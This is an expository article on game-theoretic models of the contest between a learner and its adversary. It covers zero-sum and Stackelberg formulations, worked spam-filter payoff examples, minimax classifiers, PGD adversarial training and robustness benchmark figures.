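# Zero-sum and Stackelberg models of the contest between a learner and its adversary

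## Two separate questions: what the adversary wants and who moves first

Adversarial machine learning is the study of predictive models that people try to defeat. Spammers reword their messages to get past filters, fraudsters change the pattern of their transactions, and attackers alter an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's predicted label. In each case, people change the data in response to the model. Once a spam filter is deployed, spammers adapt to it, so its accuracy on last year's spam can be a poor guide to its accuracy next month.

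Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help a learner plan for an adversary's response. The learner (or defender) chooses the predictive model, and the adversary (or attacker) alters data in response to the model or in anticipation of it. Each player has a payoff for every combination of moves, and a loss is a payoff with the sign reversed.

What the adversary wants and who moves first are separate features of a game, though they are easy to confuse. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the adversary wants exactly what harms the learner. In a non-zero-sum game, the players' goals conflict only in part. A Stackelberg game is defined by its order of moves, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower observes it before replying. A game can be both zero-sum and Stackelberg, as in adversarial training, one of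 the best-known defences for neural networks.

### The spam filter as a game

Suppose a mail provider must choose a filter and a spammer wants messages to be read. The provider's moves are the possible filters, in practice the possible settings of a classifier's weights. The spammer's moves are ways of writing mail. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) write the learner's loss as a sum of two parts: the errors on ordinary, unmanipulated data and the errors on data that the adversary produces. The adversary's loss covers only the adversary's own data, so the learner's loss is not always the adversary's gain. If the provider throws away a customer's bank statement, for example, the provider loses something and the spammer gains nothing. Benfield and colleagues report a similar argument that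 Brückner and Scheffer made in 2011: a fraudster wants profit from phished account details, and that profit is not simply the inverse of the filter's success rate.

The spammer can attack at two stages. In evasion, the attacker takes the fitted model as given and alters the inputs it will classify, e.g. by misspelling the words that the filter weighs most heavily. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data before the learner fits the model, perhaps by getting spam into the messages that users have marked as legitimate. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* describes the poisoning threat, in which the adversary changes training data so that the algorithm learns to make errors.

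The stage of the attack suggests an order of play but does not settle it. Since evasion comes after deployment, Benfield and colleagues make the learner the leader: the provider has already set up the filter when the spammer starts to rewrite. Poisoning comes before fitting, which makes the learner the follower. But timing matters to the game only insofar as it affects what each player knows. A spammer who writes next month's mail with no way of probing the filter can be modelled as moving at the same time as the provider, because neither knows the other's choice. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) raises this objection to learner-first models, arguing that it is unrealistic in practice to assume the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier. Vorobeychik (2016), in *Adversarial AI*, is much more favourable to the learner-first order. He works from security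 games, the models behind some real patrol and checkpoint schedules, in which the defender allocates resources and then the attacker responds. He regards this sequence as the major conceptual advance of those games and thinks it carries over to machine learning.

### Payoffs against order

Two kinds of payoff and three orders of play make six kinds of game. Adversarial training has a definite place among them. It fits a model to inputs perturbed to be as harmful as possible to that model, within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change to an input that the adversary may make. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, state the problem as

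$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|\bar{x}-x\|\le \varepsilon} L(C_\theta(\bar{x}),\, y),$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, $C_\theta(\bar{x})$ for its output on the altered input, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss. The expectation averages over the inputs and labels that the network will meet. A single $L$ serves both players. The learner pushes it down and the adversary pushes it up, which makes the game zero-sum. The maximum sits inside the minimum, so the adversary chooses $\bar{x}$ with θ already in view, and that makes the learner the leader. Gao and colleagues also analyse the contest with the adversary leading and with simultaneous moves, so the same payoffs can appear in every row of the table below.

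Several papers model the contest as a non-zero-sum game. Brückner and Scheffer studied a "static prediction game", in which the players choose simultaneously, and later a Stackelberg prediction game, in which the learner commits first. Mei and Zhu (2015) model poisoning as a two-level problem in which the learner is the follower.

| Order of play | Zero-sum payoffs | Non-zero-sum payoffs |
|---|---|---|
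| Simultaneous | Classifier and attack chosen blind, with one shared loss (a variant in Gao and colleagues) | Static prediction game |
| Learner first | Adversarial training | Stackelberg prediction game; the evasion model of Benfield and colleagues |
| Adversary first | Attack fixed first, classifier fitted to it (a variant in Gao and colleagues) | Poisoning as Mei and Zhu model it |

### What counts as a solution

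Let σ be the learner's strategy and τ the adversary's, with payoffs $u_L(\sigma,\tau)$ and $u_A(\sigma,\tau)$. A strategy can be a single move (pure) or a probability distribution over moves (mixed). For mixed strategies, the payoffs are expected values.

A cautious learner can look for the strategy with the best guarantee:

$$\max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau} u_L(\sigma,\tau).$$

In terms of the learner's loss, this is a minimum over σ of a maximum over τ, so the solution is a minimax strategy (writers who work with payoffs say "maximin"). The adversary's payoff $u_A$ does not appear, so the guarantee holds whatever the adversary wants. The drawback is that the strategy ignores anything the learner knows about the adversary's goals.

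A Nash equilibrium is a pair (σ\*, τ\*) from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$u_L(\sigma^*,\tau^*)\ge u_L(\sigma,\tau^*)\ \text{for all } \sigma, \qquad u_A(\sigma^*,\tau^*)\ge u_A(\sigma^*,\tau)\ \text{for all } \tau.$$

It is the usual solution for simultaneous play. For sequential play one first needs the follower's best responses. If the learner leads, these are the strategies that maximise the adversary's own payoff once σ is known:

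$$BR(\sigma)=\arg\max_{\tau} u_A(\sigma,\tau).$$

The leader then picks the σ whose best response suits it most. Here a difficulty arises that has no counterpart in the other definitions. The follower may have several best responses, equally good for the follower and very different for the leader. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, set out the two standard conventions. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one breaks them against the leader:

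$$\text{strong: } \max_{\sigma}\max_{\tau\in BR(\sigma)} u_L(\sigma,\tau), \qquad \text{weak: } \sup_{\sigma}\min_{\tau\in BR(\sigma)} u_L(\sigma,\tau).$$

The second formula has a supremum because the leader can sometimes get arbitrarily close to the best value without reaching it. Researchers who study bilevel problems (optimisation problems constrained by another player's optimisation problem) call the same pair "optimistic" and "pessimistic". Benfield and colleagues use the pessimistic rule for evasion, since a spammer who is indifferent between options has no reason to choose the one that helps the filter. They find the optimistic rule more defensible for poisoning, where the follower is a learner fitting a model and is presumably not trying to harm anyone.

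In zero-sum games most of these distinctions collapse. Start with an inequality that holds for any payoff function:

$$\max_{\sigma}\min_{\tau} u_L(\sigma,\tau)\;\le\;\min_{\tau}\max_{\sigma} u_L(\sigma,\tau).$$

The learner moves first on the left side of the inequality and second on the right, in both cases against an opponent trying to harm it. To prove the inequality, note that for any σ and τ, the learner's worst-case payoff from playing σ is at most $u_L(\sigma,\tau)$, which is at most the best payoff it could get against τ. Choosing the σ that maximizes the first quantity and the τ that minimizes the last gives the result. So against a pure antagonist, seeing the other side's move never hurts, and with pure strategies it can help a great deal. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows a hand first loses every time to a competent opponent.

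Von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that the two sides of the inequality are equal in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, provided the players may use mixed strategies, which choose moves at random. The common number is the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability one third loses nothing by announcing those probabilities. The theory included a leader and a follower from early on. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) recounts how von Neumann and Morgenstern explained the value through two auxiliary games. In one, the first player chooses a mixed strategy and the second replies knowing the probabilities but not the draw; in the other, the order is reversed. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that, as a consequence, a player's minimax strategies,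 Nash strategies and optimal mixed commitments are the same in a two-player zero-sum game.

The theorem depends on mixed strategies or some other condition that serves the same purpose. A provider that ships one neural network plays a pure strategy. Gao and colleagues stress that with networks of a fixed structure, the simultaneous game has no Nash equilibrium, but the learner-first game has a Stackelberg equilibrium. So the order of play can matter in adversarial training even when the payoff is zero-sum.

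### A filter and a spammer, worked in full

Suppose the provider can run an aggressive filter or a tolerant one, and the spammer can disguise mail or send it plain. Each cell of the table lists the learner's payoff first.

| | Spammer disguises | Spammer sends plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive filter** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Tolerant filter** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The numbers come from an example in Conitzer, with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs, which changes neither player's choice. They could describe a spam filter and a spammer. An aggressive filter catches all plain spam, so the spammer disguises mail and gets some through. A tolerant filter lets the milder plain advertising pass. Disguising it would then waste the spammer's effort and make the message harder to read. Users would also be worse off, because they could no longer recognise the advertising for what it is.

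If the players move simultaneously, the provider should use the aggressive filter, which gets it 2 rather than 1 if the mail is disguised and 4 rather than 3 if it is plain. The spammer can work this out, so it disguises its mail to get 1 rather than 0. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore aggressive/disguised, and the provider gets 2. The outcome is the same if the spammer leads, because the provider will answer any commitment with the aggressive filter, so the spammer commits to disguise.

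Now suppose the provider commits first. If it commits to the aggressive filter, the spammer disguises its mail and the provider gets 2. If it commits to the tolerant filter, the spammer would get 0 from disguised mail and 1 from plain mail, so it sends plain mail and the provider gets 3. The provider gains by committing to a filter it would never choose in the simultaneous game.

The provider must be bound to its choice of filter. Announcing the choice is not enough, because the provider could gain one more unit by quietly switching back to the aggressive filter, however the spammer writes. The spammer would expect this switch and disguise the mail anyway. Commitment here means that the other player observes the leader's choice and the leader does not revise it after the response.

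The provider can do better still by committing to a mixture. Suppose it runs the aggressive filter on a share $p$ of messages, drawn at random, and the spammer knows $p$ but not the draw for any given message. Disguised mail then earns the spammer $p$ on average, and plain mail earns $1-p$. For $p$ below one half, the spammer sends plain mail and the provider gets $4p+3(1-p)=3+p$. For $p$ above one half, the spammer disguises its mail and the provider gets $2p+(1-p)=1+p$, which is never more than 2. At exactly one half, the spammer is indifferent. If it sends plain mail, the provider gets 3.5, the most that any commitment can achieve. If it disguises its mail, the provider gets 1.5.

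The spammer must not see the outcome of the draw. If the provider tossed a coin, permanently installed the chosen filter and let the spammer inspect it, the spammer would disguise against the aggressive filter and send plain against the tolerant one. The learner would average 2.5, worse than the 3 it gets by committing to "tolerant".

The calculation generalises to any finite two-player game. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best mixed commitment. As Conitzer explains, for each of the follower's pure replies, the method finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those to which that reply is a best response. The leader then commits to the best of these strategies. In the filter game this means maximising $1+p$ over $p\ge 1/2$, which gives 2, and $3+p$ over $p\le 1/2$, which gives 3.5. Each step is a linear program (a linear objective under linear constraints), so the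 total computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium when the payoffs are not zero-sum.

Now make the spammer a pure antagonist. Keep the learner's payoffs and replace the spammer's by their negatives:

| | Spammer disguises | Spammer sends plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive filter** | 2, −2 | 4, −4 |
| **Tolerant filter** | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |

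Disguise is now better for the spammer against either filter, since it always lowers the learner's payoff by two. The learner gets 2 under every order of play. In simultaneous play, the learner chooses the aggressive filter and the spammer disguises, which gives the learner 2. If the learner leads by committing to the aggressive filter with probability $p$, the spammer disguises regardless and the learner gets $1+p$, which is largest at $p=1$, where it equals 2. If the spammer leads and disguises a share $q$ of the mail, the learner responds with the aggressive filter and gets $2q+4(1-q)=4-2q$, which the spammer minimizes by setting $q=1$, again leaving the learner with 2.

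### Why partial alignment gives commitment its value

The two versions of the game differ in the tolerant row. In the original, when a spammer facing the tolerant filter switches from disguise to plain mail, the spammer gains one unit and the learner gains two. The learner can bring about this mutually beneficial change by choosing the tolerant filter. Against a pure antagonist no such change exists, because any reply the antagonist prefers is by definition worse for the learner. The learner can then only limit the damage, which a minimax strategy already does.

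Commitment can benefit the leader in this way only if the players' interests partly align, but partial alignment is not always enough. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* identifies a class of non-zero-sum games, called "weakly unilaterally competitive", in which the leader still gets no more than its minimax guarantee. Roughly, these are games in which a player who gains by changing its own move never helps the opponent, which rules out changes like the spammer's switch to plain mail.

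Optimal commitment to a mixed strategy never hurts the leader, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor or the leader can break them with a small change to its strategy. As Conitzer explains, the leader can always commit to its own part of a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to it. When ties can go either way, the leader has a range of equilibrium payoffs, and *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that these payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its Nash payoffs. In games without accidental ties, the leader's commitment payoff is at least as large as its Nash payoff, which is at least as large as its minimax guarantee. For the filter, the minimax guarantee and the Nash payoff are both 2, and the commitment payoff is 3.5.

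The learner's payoff of 3.5 depends on an indifferent spammer choosing plain mail. The usual defence of this assumption, which also goes back to von Stengel and Zamir, is that the strong and weak formulas give the same value for almost all games. The filter game shows why. At $p=0.49$ the spammer strictly prefers plain mail and the learner gets 3.49, so the learner can get as close to 3.5 as it likes without relying on how the spammer breaks ties.

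Bulinski and colleagues accept this but point to a remaining weakness. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off, and they prove that when the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is, with probability one, either pure or unstable. This problem cannot arise in zero-sum games, because all the follower's best responses give the leader the same payoff. *On the commitment value* shows that in games without accidental ties, a pure optimal commitment is always part of a Nash equilibrium. So if committing gives the leader a higher payoff than every Nash equilibrium, the best commitment must be mixed and is therefore almost certain to be unstable.

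In the filter game, the gap at the even mixture is two units, 3.5 against 1.5, and moving to $p=0.49$ still leaves the learner exposed to a spammer who slightly misjudges the odds. The learner can reduce this risk by choosing a smaller $p$. For $p$ below one half, the spammer loses $1-2p$ by disguising, and each unit of this safety margin lowers the learner's payoff by half a unit. At $p=0.4$ the learner still gets 3.4, and the spammer would have to misjudge the difference between the two options by 0.2 before disguise looked attractive.

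## The case for assuming the worst: zero-sum minimax defences

In the filter game, a provider that runs the aggressive filter on 40% of messages earns 3.4 if it is right about the spammer's payoffs. If it is wrong and the spammer disguises mail regardless, the same mixture earns 1.4. Running the aggressive filter on every message earns at least 2 against any spammer, so a provider that knows little about what spammers want has good reason to do that instead.

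The same reasoning applies to any predictive model. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of moves open to the adversary, and $R(\theta,a)$ the learner's expected loss when it uses model θ and the adversary plays $a$. The minimax learner solves

$$v=\min_\theta\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} R(\theta,a),$$

and its loss is then at most $v$, whatever the adversary wants. A learner can therefore use the zero-sum model without believing that its adversary is a pure antagonist. The bound even covers a sensor that fails with no purpose at all. The learner can also publish its model, since the bound already allows for an adversary who has studied it.

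The hard part is choosing $\mathcal{A}$, because a set that is too small leaves out real attacks and one that is too large makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

### Any distribution with the right mean and covariance

In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assume that the learner knows only the mean and covariance matrix of each class, i.e. the average of each feature and how the features vary together. The adversary may pick any probability distributions with those means and covariances. The learner looks for the boundary with the smallest worst-case probability of error.

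An earlier conference paper, *Minimax Probability Machine* by Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, derives the solution for a linear boundary. It relies on a theorem about how much probability a distribution can place on the wrong side of a plane. If the plane lies κ standard deviations from the class mean, the answer is at most $1/(1+\kappa^2)$, and some distribution attains it. The learner therefore pushes the boundary as many standard deviations as possible from both classes at once. For a boundary with direction $a$, class means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, this means maximising

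$$\kappa(a)=\frac{a^\top(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_1a}+\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_2a}}.$$

The problem is convex, and solving it takes about as much computation as fitting a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. The guaranteed accuracy is $\kappa^2/(1+\kappa^2)$.

Lanckriet and colleagues show that, in this model, a learner who assumed both classes were Gaussian (bell-shaped) would choose the same boundary as one who assumed the worst case. Only the predicted accuracy would differ. Under the Gaussian assumption it would be $\Phi(\kappa)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At κ = 2, the worst-case guarantee is 80% and the Gaussian prediction is 97.7%.

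The conference paper compares the guarantee with held-out accuracy on five standard datasets. The table adds the accuracy the Gaussian formula would predict from the same κ.

| Dataset (linear boundary) | Worst-case guarantee | Gaussian prediction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 98% | 96.0% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 99% | 97.2% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 91% | 85.4% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 75% | 73.8% |
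| Sonar | 62.4% | 90% | 75.1% |

The guarantee held every time, but it was 13 to 43 points too low. The Gaussian prediction was too high every time, by 15 points on the sonar data. On the diabetes data, the guarantee was below the 50% that tossing a coin guarantees against any distribution. A learner who took the worst case literally and could randomise would therefore toss a coin instead of using a classifier that is right almost three times in four. The guarantee also assumes that the learner has the correct means and covariances, but in practice it must estimate them from data. Lanckriet and colleagues leave the effect of those estimates as an open question.

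### Deleting the most useful features

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) models a much more specific adversary, which can set up to K features of each example to zero and can choose different features for different examples. The paper's motivating cases include dead camera pixels and spam keywords such as "hurricane", which may predict spam very well in the training data and then disappear from later mail.

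Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 and let the classifier predict the sign of $w\cdot x$. The margin $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and each feature contributes $y\,w_jx_j$ to it. The adversary does the most damage by deleting the K largest contributions. If $s$ is their sum, the worst-case hinge loss (the loss that an SVM minimises) is

$$\max(0,\;1-y\,w\cdot x+s).$$

The learner minimises the sum of these losses plus the usual SVM penalty on large weights. Searching every set of K features for every example would be impractical, but Globerson and Roweis show that a linear program finds the same maximum. Replacing that program with its dual turns the game into a single quadratic program that can be solved in polynomial time.

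The resulting classifier avoids relying on any one feature. If three features contribute 3, 1 and 1 to an example's margin, deleting the first cuts the margin from 5 to 2. With contributions of 1.7, 1.7 and 1.6, the margin is also 5, but deleting any one feature leaves at least 3.3.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on handwritten digits and on spam, with small training sets of 50 images per digit and 50 emails. As they removed more pixels at random from the test images, the minimax classifier's error rose more slowly than the SVM's. On a public spam dataset, the minimax classifier beat the SVM even with no words deleted, presumably because the SVM overfitted or the spam was changing. On one researcher's own email, it did better until about 20 words were deleted, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

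### A small change to every feature

Now let the adversary shift every feature by up to ε. For a linear classifier, one can solve this game by hand. Let the loss ℓ decrease as the margin grows. For a given example, the adversary wants to choose the shifts $\delta_j$ that make $y\,w\cdot\delta$ as small as possible. This is a sum of separate terms $y\,w_j\delta_j$, so the adversary can minimise each one on its own by setting $\delta_j=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_j)$. Each term then equals $-\varepsilon|w_j|$, which gives

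$$\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\ell\big(y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big),\qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_j|w_j|.$$

The learner can now fit $w$ by minimising the right-hand side, which no longer involves an adversary. The attack subtracts ε from the margin for each unit of weight, however useful the feature is.

Take two features whose average values, multiplied by the label, are 1 and 0.2, and let ε = 0.3.

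| Weights | Mean margin, no attack | Mean margin, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The second, weaker feature helps when there is no attack. Under attack, each unit of weight on it adds 0.2 but also subtracts 0.3, so the learner does better without it. The feature stops helping at ε = 0.2, where the attack budget equals the feature's average.

The loss depends on more than the mean margin, but the conclusion often still holds. Suppose the features vary independently within each class, ℓ is convex, and the weak feature starts with zero weight. Adding a little weight to it changes the expected worst-case loss in proportion to the average slope of ℓ times 0.2 − 0.3. Both factors are negative, so the loss increases. Because the problem is convex, no solution further away is better, and the optimal weight is exactly zero. A feature with an average slightly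 above ε still gets some weight, but less than it would without the attack. If the features are correlated, a weak one may be worth keeping because it cancels noise in a strong one.

The weak feature is worth keeping if the adversary can delete features, even though it is worth dropping against small shifts. If both features are at their averages and the adversary can delete either one, weights (1, 1) guarantee a margin of 0.2, while weights (1, 0) guarantee only 0. A learner that assumes the worst therefore still has to decide what the adversary can do, and that decision can reverse which defence is best.

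### Adversarial training of a neural network

For a neural network there is no simple formula for the worst shift, because the loss is a complicated function of the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, keep the same min-max objective and search for the worst shift numerically. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within its budget.
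2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.
3. Repeat step 2 several times.
4. Update the network's weights with an ordinary gradient step, using the attacked images with their original labels.
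5. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

Steps 1 to 3 are a form of projected gradient descent (PGD). In symbols, step 2 is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_xL(\theta,x^t,y)\big),$$

where Π pulls the image back into the budget. A single step of size ε from the original image, the "fast gradient sign method", is exactly the optimal attack on the linear classifier above. For neural networks it is a poor substitute. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε overfitted to those attacks and had no robustness to PGD.

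Step 4 holds the attacked image fixed while changing the network, even though a changed network will face a different attack. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the attacked image still gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth and the attack is the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition quite holds for these networks, and alternating between attacks and updates need not converge in general. In their experiments, though, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

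They also checked whether PGD finds attacks close to the worst possible. For several test images, they started it from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better. The clustering is good evidence about gradient attacks, but it doesn't prove that no worse attack exists within the budget.

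The networks also had to be large. A boundary that separates two sets of points may still cut through the small boxes of allowed changes around them, and a boundary that avoids the boxes can be much more complicated. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the best network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8% at ε = 8/255, a change of up to 8 in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255.

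These figures are estimates, unlike the guarantees for linear models, where the learner computes the worst case exactly. For a network, the learner computes the loss under the best attack anyone has tried, and that attack maximises cross-entropy, a surrogate for the number of errors. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

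### Robust accuracy in 2026

As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 on the public leaderboard RobustBench was 73.71%. The score is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues describe the top network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained it with 300 million synthetic images, and it classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists the network first.

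The 73.71% figure seems safer to use than the higher ones some sources give. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. But RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack reduces that to 73.10%. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report their own measurement of 74.97% for a different kind of network, which was not in the leaderboard's top three in April.

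It is a large improvement on 45.8%, especially because AutoAttack is a tougher test than PGD alone. But an attacker can still defeat the best listed model on more than a quarter of images with changes that are hard to see. More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which predict performance from model size, data and computation, and estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

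### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Since spammers and fraudsters are after profit, a minimax learner protects itself against some moves that they have no reason to make, and this protection makes it less accurate on ordinary data. For 41 of the robust CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate than these ordinary networks.

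In the two-feature classifier, dropping the weak feature lowers the mean margin by 0.2 when there is no attack and raises it by 0.1 when there is one. The robust weights therefore have the larger mean margin only if the adversary attacks more than two thirds of inputs. Many mail providers and banks will face a much lower share, though they may care far more about an attacked input than an ordinary one.

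Defenders of the minimax approach can reply that the adversary's budget already limits the pessimism. Some limit is unavoidable, because an adversary who could delete every feature would leave nothing to classify, and Mądry and colleagues point out that one who could change each pixel by more than half its range could turn every image grey. Within such limits, the learner can choose how cautious to be. Globerson and Roweis did this by tuning K, the number of adversarial deletions the classifier plans for. When 50 pixels were deleted at random from images of fours and sevens, the classifier told the digits apart best with K = 25, and planning for more deletions made the errors worse.

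A learner worried about excessive caution should try a smaller budget before abandoning the minimax approach. This does not fully answer the objection, because a budget limits how much the adversary can do without accounting for what it would choose to do. In the filter game, the spammer does disguise mail when it faces the aggressive filter, so the learner cannot leave disguise out of $\mathcal{A}$ and must settle for 2. The learner can do better only by using the fact that this spammer prefers plain mail when the filter is tolerant enough, and no value of ε can represent that preference.

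A budget can also allow changes that should not count as attacks because they make an image's original label wrong. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that human accuracy on attacked images would also level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the images no longer fit their original labels. One picture of a horse had changed enough that people disagreed with the label "horse". A minimax learner has to use some of its capacity trying to match the original labels on such images. Bartoldson and colleagues propose redefining the attack so that it produces only images that still fit their labels.

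### Attacks outside the budget

The bound $v$ covers every move in $\mathcal{A}$ and no others. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of ε = 0.3 and tested it with other budgets. It remained robust at smaller values, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon above 0.3. A learner may therefore lose most of its protection against an adversary who slightly exceeds the training budget.

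The adversary can also make a different kind of change. A limit of ε on the change to each pixel does not account for rotating the image or placing a sticker over part of it, since either can change some pixels by far more than ε. It also does not account for poisoning the training data. Even when two limits look similar, a network that resists attacks under one may fail under the other. For example, one may limit the largest change to any pixel and the other the total change across the image. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, therefore attacks each model under three such measures of the size of a change, including models that RobustBench ranks under only one.

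## Simultaneous moves, and models in which the adversary moves first

A perturbation budget lets the adversary make any change within a fixed limit without penalty, and no change beyond it. Spammers face a more gradual constraint. Each disguised word takes some effort or weakens the sales pitch, so a spammer will stop disguising a message once the effort and the weaker pitch outweigh the value of getting it delivered. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) includes these penalties in the adversary's payoff.

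### The cheapest disguise, and one adjustment to it

The learner in Dalvi and colleagues' model starts with naive Bayes, a standard spam filter that scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer knows the scores and looks for the lowest-cost way to get below the threshold. Suppose a message is 3 points over, and the spammer can add innocent words that lower the total by 2, 1.5 and 0.5, at a cost of one unit each. Adding the first two words gets the message through at the lowest cost, 2 units. The spammer adds them if delivery is worth more than that, and otherwise sends the original. When the changes have different costs, finding the lowest-cost combination is hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues approximate it as closely as they like by rounding the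 scores and using dynamic programming.

The learner then works out what spam will look like after this treatment. Let $A(x)$ be the message the spammer sends in place of $x$. The probability that a piece of spam arrives as $x'$ is now

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam}).$$

The learner uses this probability in naive Bayes in place of the old one. A message that would be the easiest disguise for a lot of common spam now looks suspicious, even though the old filter would have passed it. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the original filter missed 94 when none were disguised and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. The adjusted filter missed 93 of the disguised messages.

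This solution is neither minimax nor a Nash equilibrium. The spammer's disguise is a best response to the original filter. Once the learner replaces that filter with the adjusted one, which is a best response to the disguise, the spammer has no reason to keep the disguise.

This leaves the learner exposed, as the formula shows. Suppose the original filter would block a spam message that is worth disguising. A spammer who follows the plan never sends that message as it stands, and never uses it as a disguise for another, because a disguise has to pass the original filter. So $P_A$ is zero, and the adjusted filter lets the message through. The experiment had 387 such spam messages, and by the formula, a spammer who stopped disguising them would get every one delivered. A minimax learner could not make this mistake, because undisguised spam is one of the moves open to its adversary. The same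 reasoning also stopped the adjusted filter from blocking the two legitimate messages that the original had blocked by mistake.

Dalvi and colleagues considered looking for an equilibrium, and they prove that one exists in the special case where each change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. But finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message, and in general the number of moves grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They also thought it highly unrealistic to assume that the opponent plays optimally. Their own model still assumes that the players know a lot. Lowd and Meek object in *Adversarial Learning* that a real attacker does not have perfect knowledge of the classifier.

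When Dalvi and colleagues let both players keep adjusting, play did not converge, and the learner's average payoff eventually alternated between two values. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, which made those words evidence of spam. When the spammer then dropped them, they became evidence of legitimate mail again.

### A filter and a sender who choose at the same time

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, look for a point at which neither side wants to adjust any further. The learner chooses the weights $w$ of a linear classifier. The adversary turns each training message $x_i$ into $\dot x_i$, which represents how mail of that kind will have changed by the time the filter is in use. Neither sees the other's choice. Their costs are

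$$C_L(w,\dot x)=\sum_i c_{L,i}\,\ell_L(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\rho_L\,\Omega_L(w),$$

$$C_A(w,\dot x)=\sum_i c_{A,i}\,\ell_A(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\rho_A\,\Omega_A(x,\dot x).$$

The label $y_i$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and the weights $c$ set how much each message matters to each player. $\Omega_L$ is a regulariser, a penalty on complicated models. $\Omega_A$ penalises the adversary for moving messages far from the originals, and the ρ's set the strength of the two penalties.

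The adversary here represents everyone who sends mail, whether spam or legitimate. All senders want their messages delivered, so in the filters that Brückner and colleagues build, the adversary's loss $\ell_A$ rises with the spam score whatever the label. The learner and the adversary therefore have opposite goals for spam and the same goal for legitimate mail.

Brückner and colleagues argue that it is rational to play a Nash equilibrium of this game only if four assumptions hold:

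1. Both players act simultaneously.
2. Both know both cost functions and every move open to either player.
3. Both act rationally, in the sense of seeking their own lowest cost.
4. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

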